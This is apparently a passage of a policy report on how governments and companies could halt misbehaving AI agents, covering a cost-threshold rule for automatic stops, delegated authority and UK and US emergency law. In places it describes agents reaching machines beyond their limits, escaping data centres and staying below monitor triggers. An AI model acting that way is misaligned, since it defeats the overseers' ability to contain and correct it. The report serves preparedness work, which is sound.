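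China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Guidelines from a national standards committee define four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that start when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. One voluntary Chinese framework has "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. These lines depend on what a model can do in tests, which a company can assess over weeks, whereas an incident needs triggers based on what the model is doing at that moment.

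### A rule for acting without a meeting

Whether to act on an alarm at once depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, H the harm averted by acting now instead of later, and C the cost of a false stop. Acting now is better on average if

pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (H + C)

Here H is net of the cost of a justified stop. The rule for the benefits department's shutdown, p × D > C, includes that cost whether the alarm is true or false. The two rules are equivalent if D = H + C.

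The figures below are invented to show how the threshold moves.

| Action | H | C | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one test run | £5 million | £50,000 | 1% |
| Suspend one company's agents | £500 million | £20 million | 4% |
| Suspend a model that essential services depend on | £500 million | £5 billion | 91% |

For the same harm at stake, the threshold ranges from 4% to 91% depending on how much damage a mistake would do. A machine could reasonably make the first two decisions on weak evidence, but the third needs near certainty, which an automatic monitor will rarely provide.

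H also depends on how long people would take to decide. Suppose the harm is £1 million when the alarm sounds and doubles every hour. Waiting nine hours for a committee adds £511 million, so the threshold for suspending the agents is about 4%. If a duty officer can decide within an hour, waiting adds only £1 million and the threshold rises to 95%. In that case the machine should usually leave the decision to the officer.

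When emergencies are rare, most alarms from even a good monitor are false. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99% of emergencies but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Only about 9% of alarms would then be real. Suspending the agents at each alarm would still be worthwhile, because the false stops would cost about £73 million a year, compared with an average annual saving of £181 million. Suspending the essential model would not be worthwhile unless false alarms fell to about one ordinary day in 10,000.

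The rule leaves out some important things. The people harmed by a false stop may not be those whom stopping protects, and a sum in pounds is a poor measure of a patient's death. Staff who have been through three or four false stops in a year may also switch the monitor off, however well it performs on average. And people can often learn more about an alarm within minutes. A brief halt gives them time to do this with little disruption, and they can then apply the rule again with a better estimate of p.

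### Five levels of decision

The lower an action's C, the further from the centre of government the decision can be made. The table shows one possible arrangement. Its triggers and time limits are examples, and no government has adopted them as a set.

| Who decides | Action | Trigger | First time limit | Ease of undoing it | Authority today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | disconnects its own system | an intruder or agent gains administrator access | review within 1 hour | easy, unless people depend on the service | control of its own system |
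| AI company | ends a run or suspends a model's agents | an agent reaches machines outside its limits | review within 1 hour | easy for tests, harder for products in use | control of its own system, and customer contracts |
| Cloud provider | freezes named accounts without deleting them | the developer or an agency identifies accounts running the agent | 24 hours | fairly easy if the data survive | customer contracts |
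| Technical agency | orders organisations to disconnect a product | the same agent appears in two organisations | 48 hours | varies with the product | in the US, over federal systems only; in Britain, none |
| Minister | confirms, extends or lifts the agency's order | the order is about to expire | 7 days, then Parliament | varies with the order | emergency regulations; more specific powers are in a bill |

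Usually, only the first two decisions could be left to a machine. A person at the cloud provider or the agency would have to check who was asking and what else the order would stop, but could do so without a committee. The minister's decision comes after the first halt, when there is time to think, and is not delegated in advance.

### Operators and AI companies

An operator needs no new law to switch off its own system, as the benefits department showed in November. An AI company can also stop its own tests, and Anthropic has already delegated some of those decisions to a machine. Suspending a product that customers are using is harder because the company may owe them a service. Its contracts could give it the right to suspend agents, and it could tell customers what would trigger a suspension.

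A criminal who wants a service offline may imitate the behaviour known to trigger an automatic stop. In the earlier example, tripling the number of false alarms would cut the chance that an alarm is true from 9% to 3%, below the 4% threshold. The company can defend against this by keeping each automatic stop small, such as one account or one group of agents, so that the attacker gains little. It could also require two independent signs before a wider stop, and hand over to a person after a set number of stops in a day. Keeping the trigger's exact threshold secret would help against criminals as well as against an agent trying to stay below it.

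The more useful a model becomes, the more harm a mistaken suspension does. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at the main AI providers could bring down services from banking to healthcare. Mistakenly suspending one widely used model could have some of the same effects. Exempting hospitals would spare them the disruption, but it would leave a faulty model running where its mistakes might be most dangerous. Often the company would do better to suspend only the agents that can act on other systems and let the model keep answering questions.

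Essential services could also keep a tested way of working without the model. If that cut the cost of a false stop from £5 billion to £500 million, the threshold in the last row of the first table would fall from 91% to 50%. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about much larger shutdowns, which decision-makers are more likely to authorise if they know that society can cope.

Gruetzemacher proposes that the system disconnect by default if the stopping mechanism itself fails. That suits a test cluster, where a needless stop does little harm. A hospital may need the system to stay connected by default, with a person standing by to disconnect it.

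The company then has to decide when to restart. If it lifts containment before removing the threat, the incident can start again, as OpenAI found when it resumed its tests on 7 July. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. Stopping and restarting therefore need different rules. A machine can stop an agent on a 4% chance of trouble, but a person should have good evidence that the cause is gone before restarting the agent.

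### Cloud providers

Cloud providers matter most when the developer cannot stop the agent, as with an open-weight model. Anyone running many copies of the agent probably rents the computers, and freezing that customer's account stops the copies and preserves the evidence for investigators. Cloud contracts commonly let providers suspend customers who endanger others, so a provider could often act without waiting for an order.

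The main difficulty with letting a provider freeze accounts on request is verifying who sent the request. A criminal could pose as an AI company and ask for a competitor's account to be frozen, so the provider should call the company back on a number agreed beforehand. The request also needs to name particular accounts, because freezing every account that runs a given model could take thousands of innocent businesses offline.

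Gruetzemacher points out that this kind of measure works only if the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and a capable adversary might have spread to consumers' devices. Gruetzemacher also expects a sudden jump in scale, because an agent that has escaped one data centre has probably reached many places, not two or three. A list of account names is much less useful once the agent has spread that widely.

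### Technical agencies and the question of who answers

In the United States, CISA and the National Security Agency can force only government bodies to disconnect a product, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre can only advise. A UK government policy paper on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill described a serious intrusion and said ministers would have no legal power to direct the affected organisations if something similar happened in Britain. The bill would let the secretary of state order regulated organisations to act against a threat to national security. The ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* gives isolating high-risk systems as an example of such action. A memorandum published by UK Parliament says these directions must be necessary and proportionate.

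The secretary of state could also direct regulators to act, but this would add a step because the regulators would then have to advise or instruct their sectors. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53*, the minister says this power would not extend to other government departments or the devolved governments, and that ministers would have to agree on any action with them. Responding to an attack that spread from one department to another would therefore still require cooperation.

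These powers belong to a minister, so officials would have to reach one before the powers could be used at night. Parliament could let the minister authorise a duty officer at a technical agency to give one narrow kind of order, such as disconnecting a named product from essential services for 48 hours. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety and security institutes to have formal roles in a crisis, beyond their present work of testing and advising. Britain's institute has the expertise, but the National Cyber Security Centre has more experience of handling incidents, so it would probably be best to base the officer at the Centre and keep the institute on call.

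Critics would object that nobody elected the duty officer. If the order closes a hospital's booking system by mistake, the minister could blame the officer, the officer could blame the trigger, and the patient would have nobody to hold responsible. Corn made the same complaint about committees. The remedy is to make the minister explicitly responsible for the trigger and the limits of the power, and the officer for applying them. A record of the evidence available at the time would let others judge both. Government inspectors based inside AI companies, which Wasil and colleagues propose, would also help by providing an independent source of information.

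### What ministers can order

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives the British government a very broad emergency power. The King in Council can make emergency regulations, or a senior minister can if waiting for the Council would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything needed to prevent or control an emergency, within limits that protect human rights. The act defines an emergency as a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications, health services, and supplies of money, food and energy, so a large AI incident could qualify.

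The minister must be satisfied that the emergency is happening or about to happen, that the regulations are necessary and urgently needed, and that ordinary legislation would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. Officials could save hours by drafting regulations for an AI emergency in advance. They could not make the decision automatic, because the act requires a judgement about the particular emergency.

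American emergency statutes are narrower and start with the president.

| Statute | What it allows | Why it fits AI incidents badly |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | blocking transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest | the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | closing wire communication facilities | the president must proclaim a state or threat of war |
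| Federal Power Act, section 215A | emergency orders to protect the electricity grid | it covers only the grid |

None of these statutes would fit a runaway model at a company in California well, but the third is still a useful pattern. Congress decided in advance what kind of emergency it covers, which official acts and how long orders last, and left the choice of action open. Once the president has identified a grid emergency in writing, the energy secretary can give orders without notice or a hearing, and the orders expire after 15 days unless renewed.

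### Britain's argument over a kill switch

Politicians from several British parties supported Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which would have allowed the secretary of state to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency that posed a "catastrophic risk". The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that essential systems were compromised, that an AI system had contributed, and that the result could be catastrophic.

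The clause is unusually good on how an order would be carried out. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days. If officials stepped in because a data centre seemed to be breaking these rules, its operator could ask the High Court to cancel the officials' measures or award compensation.

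However, its trigger would probably have missed the summer's incidents, because the clause covers AI systems "made available" to many people in Britain or to essential services, not an agent in a developer's internal test. The minister would also have to assess all three conditions before ordering a shutdown. The power would be strong, but using it would be slow unless the minister had settled in advance what evidence would be enough.

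MPs debated the clause in June (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed the same thing (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

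Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, found the British parliament's decision to reject an AI shutdown switch understandable. A switch in one country would be largely ineffective without the providers' cooperation, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). This is a good argument against relying on a switch to stop an attack from abroad. Closing every data centre in Britain would not stop agents running in Virginia, and it would achieve even less against open-weight copies on private machines.

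The argument is weaker when the faulty AI is one Britain uses. If a foreign model started giving hospitals dangerous instructions, an order to disconnect it would protect patients wherever the model was running. The government seems to have accepted a similar point. A week before the government rejected the kill switch, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

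In August the government had also asked for power to make companies in critical sectors restrict, disable or remove a supplier's products, according to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. That description does not exclude AI suppliers. Ministers could also keep the supplier's name secret and forbid the company that received the order from discussing it. Secrecy may be necessary during an attack, but if it lasted longer, other organisations with the same product would not be warned, and nobody outside government could tell whether the order had been a mistake.

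The government has since sought further powers through a clause introduced in October, which would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October for finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with details left to later legislation. Inspections could improve the evidence behind a trigger for delegated action, but they would not stop an AI agent acting at night, and a company with no business in Britain could ignore the inspectors.

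### Powers that nobody uses

Governments may leave even a clear power unused. During the Covid-19 pandemic, UK ministers relied on other laws rather than make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. An official who stops a service by mistake will face angry customers the same morning, while one who waits too long can say that the evidence was unclear. Officials therefore have an incentive to delay even when the cost rule favours action.

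For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists about eleven kinds of measure. The specialists put government-imposed restrictions among the least promising and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. They answered in January and February 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, and were asked how to influence developers' behaviour, not how to respond in an emergency. Their answers are therefore better evidence about the politics of passing emergency powers than about the value of those powers once in place.

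Changing what happens by default would help more than giving officials stronger powers. If a short halt starts automatically, nobody needs the courage to order it, and the minister only has to decide whether it continues. Officials who apply the rule correctly should have legal protection if the alarm turns out to be false, and the government should compensate people who lost money. Compensation also makes the government consider the cost C when it sets the threshold.

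The remaining question is what happens if the minister does nothing. An order that expires automatically protects people from a forgotten shutdown, but Gruetzemacher argues that measures against a hostile AI should stay until someone verifies that the threat is gone. One compromise is to let the wide order expire but keep the original system off. For instance, hospitals could reconnect to other products after 48 hours, but the developer could not restart the agents that caused the alarm until it had shown what went wrong.

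### Why disabling the internet is different

The most drastic ideas, all poorly suited to delegation, come from a 2025 paper by Michael Vermeer of RAND, which Gruetzemacher summarises. Vermeer considered shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and releasing other AI systems to hunt a rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources.

The first reason is that a false stop could easily cost more than the £5 billion in the example, because the internet carries payments, medical records and orders for food. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, and says that circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for them because of the harm a false positive could do. The pulse would also be irreversible in practice, because people would have to replace the equipment it damaged.

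These measures might not work either. Vermeer thought a complete global shutdown of the network particularly difficult, and an agent could survive on machines that stayed connected or were merely waiting. If a measure has only a probability q of stopping the harm, the rule becomes

p > C / (qH + C)

If H is £500 million, C is £5 billion and q is one half, the threshold rises from 91% to 95%. An internet shutdown would also cut the communications officials need to check whether the alarm was true, cancel the order and organise repairs. An AI sent to hunt another AI might have to be as unconstrained as its target, so releasing it on a false alarm could create the danger it was meant to remove.

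H might be enormous, as supporters of delegation could reply. If an AI threatened to kill millions of people or take power permanently, the formula would justify acting on a very small probability, even at a cost of trillions. But nobody can reliably tell a one in a thousand chance of such an event from a one in a million chance. A monitor set to act at such low probabilities would probably produce only false alarms, each of them a disaster. People needed minutes to reject the false nuclear warnings of the Cold War, even though that threat was much better understood.

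Gruetzemacher allows one exception, for a loss of control that has already damaged people's ability to respond. Automatic measures with extreme thresholds might then be useful, and so might a standing instruction for operators who can no longer reach anyone in charge. Such an instruction resembles Eisenhower's nuclear instructions and has the same weakness, since an attacker who cut the telephone lines could make an ordinary failure look like the end of government. It would be safer to limit the instruction to isolating local systems, because people can reconnect them.

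### Giving committees faster advice instead

A government could leave the decision to people and use AI to help them decide faster, much as Hugging Face used AI to speed up its investigation in July. The AI could summarise the evidence for a minister, estimate which services an order would interrupt and draft the order.

Suppose that assessment takes three hours, convening people two and discussion one. If AI makes assessment ten times as fast, the total falls from 6 hours to 3.3. If harm starts at £1 million and doubles every hour, the cost of waiting falls from £63 million to about £9 million. An automatic stop that costs £20 million if the alarm is false would then be worthwhile only if the probability of a real emergency were above 69%, up from 24%. Faster assessment would therefore let people keep many decisions they would otherwise have to hand to a machine.

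Faster assessment does not help with an incident that nobody has detected, and it barely shortens the time needed to gather people. An on-call official with authority to decide could use the advice within minutes, while a committee might have an excellent summary and still have to wait for its chair, but neither would be fast enough to stop a worm whose infections double in seconds.

An AI adviser can also be wrong in the same way as the system it is judging, as one of Anthropic's monitors was. An attacker might plant false evidence for the adviser to find, or the adviser might run on the same model that officials need to switch off. Governments could reduce these risks by using a model from a different developer, running it on separate machines, and having it show the original records behind each conclusion.

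Tired officials may come to approve whatever an AI adviser recommends. The AI would then be making the decision without a published trigger, a limit on what it could order or a person who felt responsible. When a decision is delegated in advance, others can at least examine the rules before they are used. Such rules are probably safer than a hurried approval for stopping a test run or a group of agents. AI advice seems better than advance delegation for a shutdown that would interrupt hospitals or banks, because the people deciding can still ask what the AI has missed.
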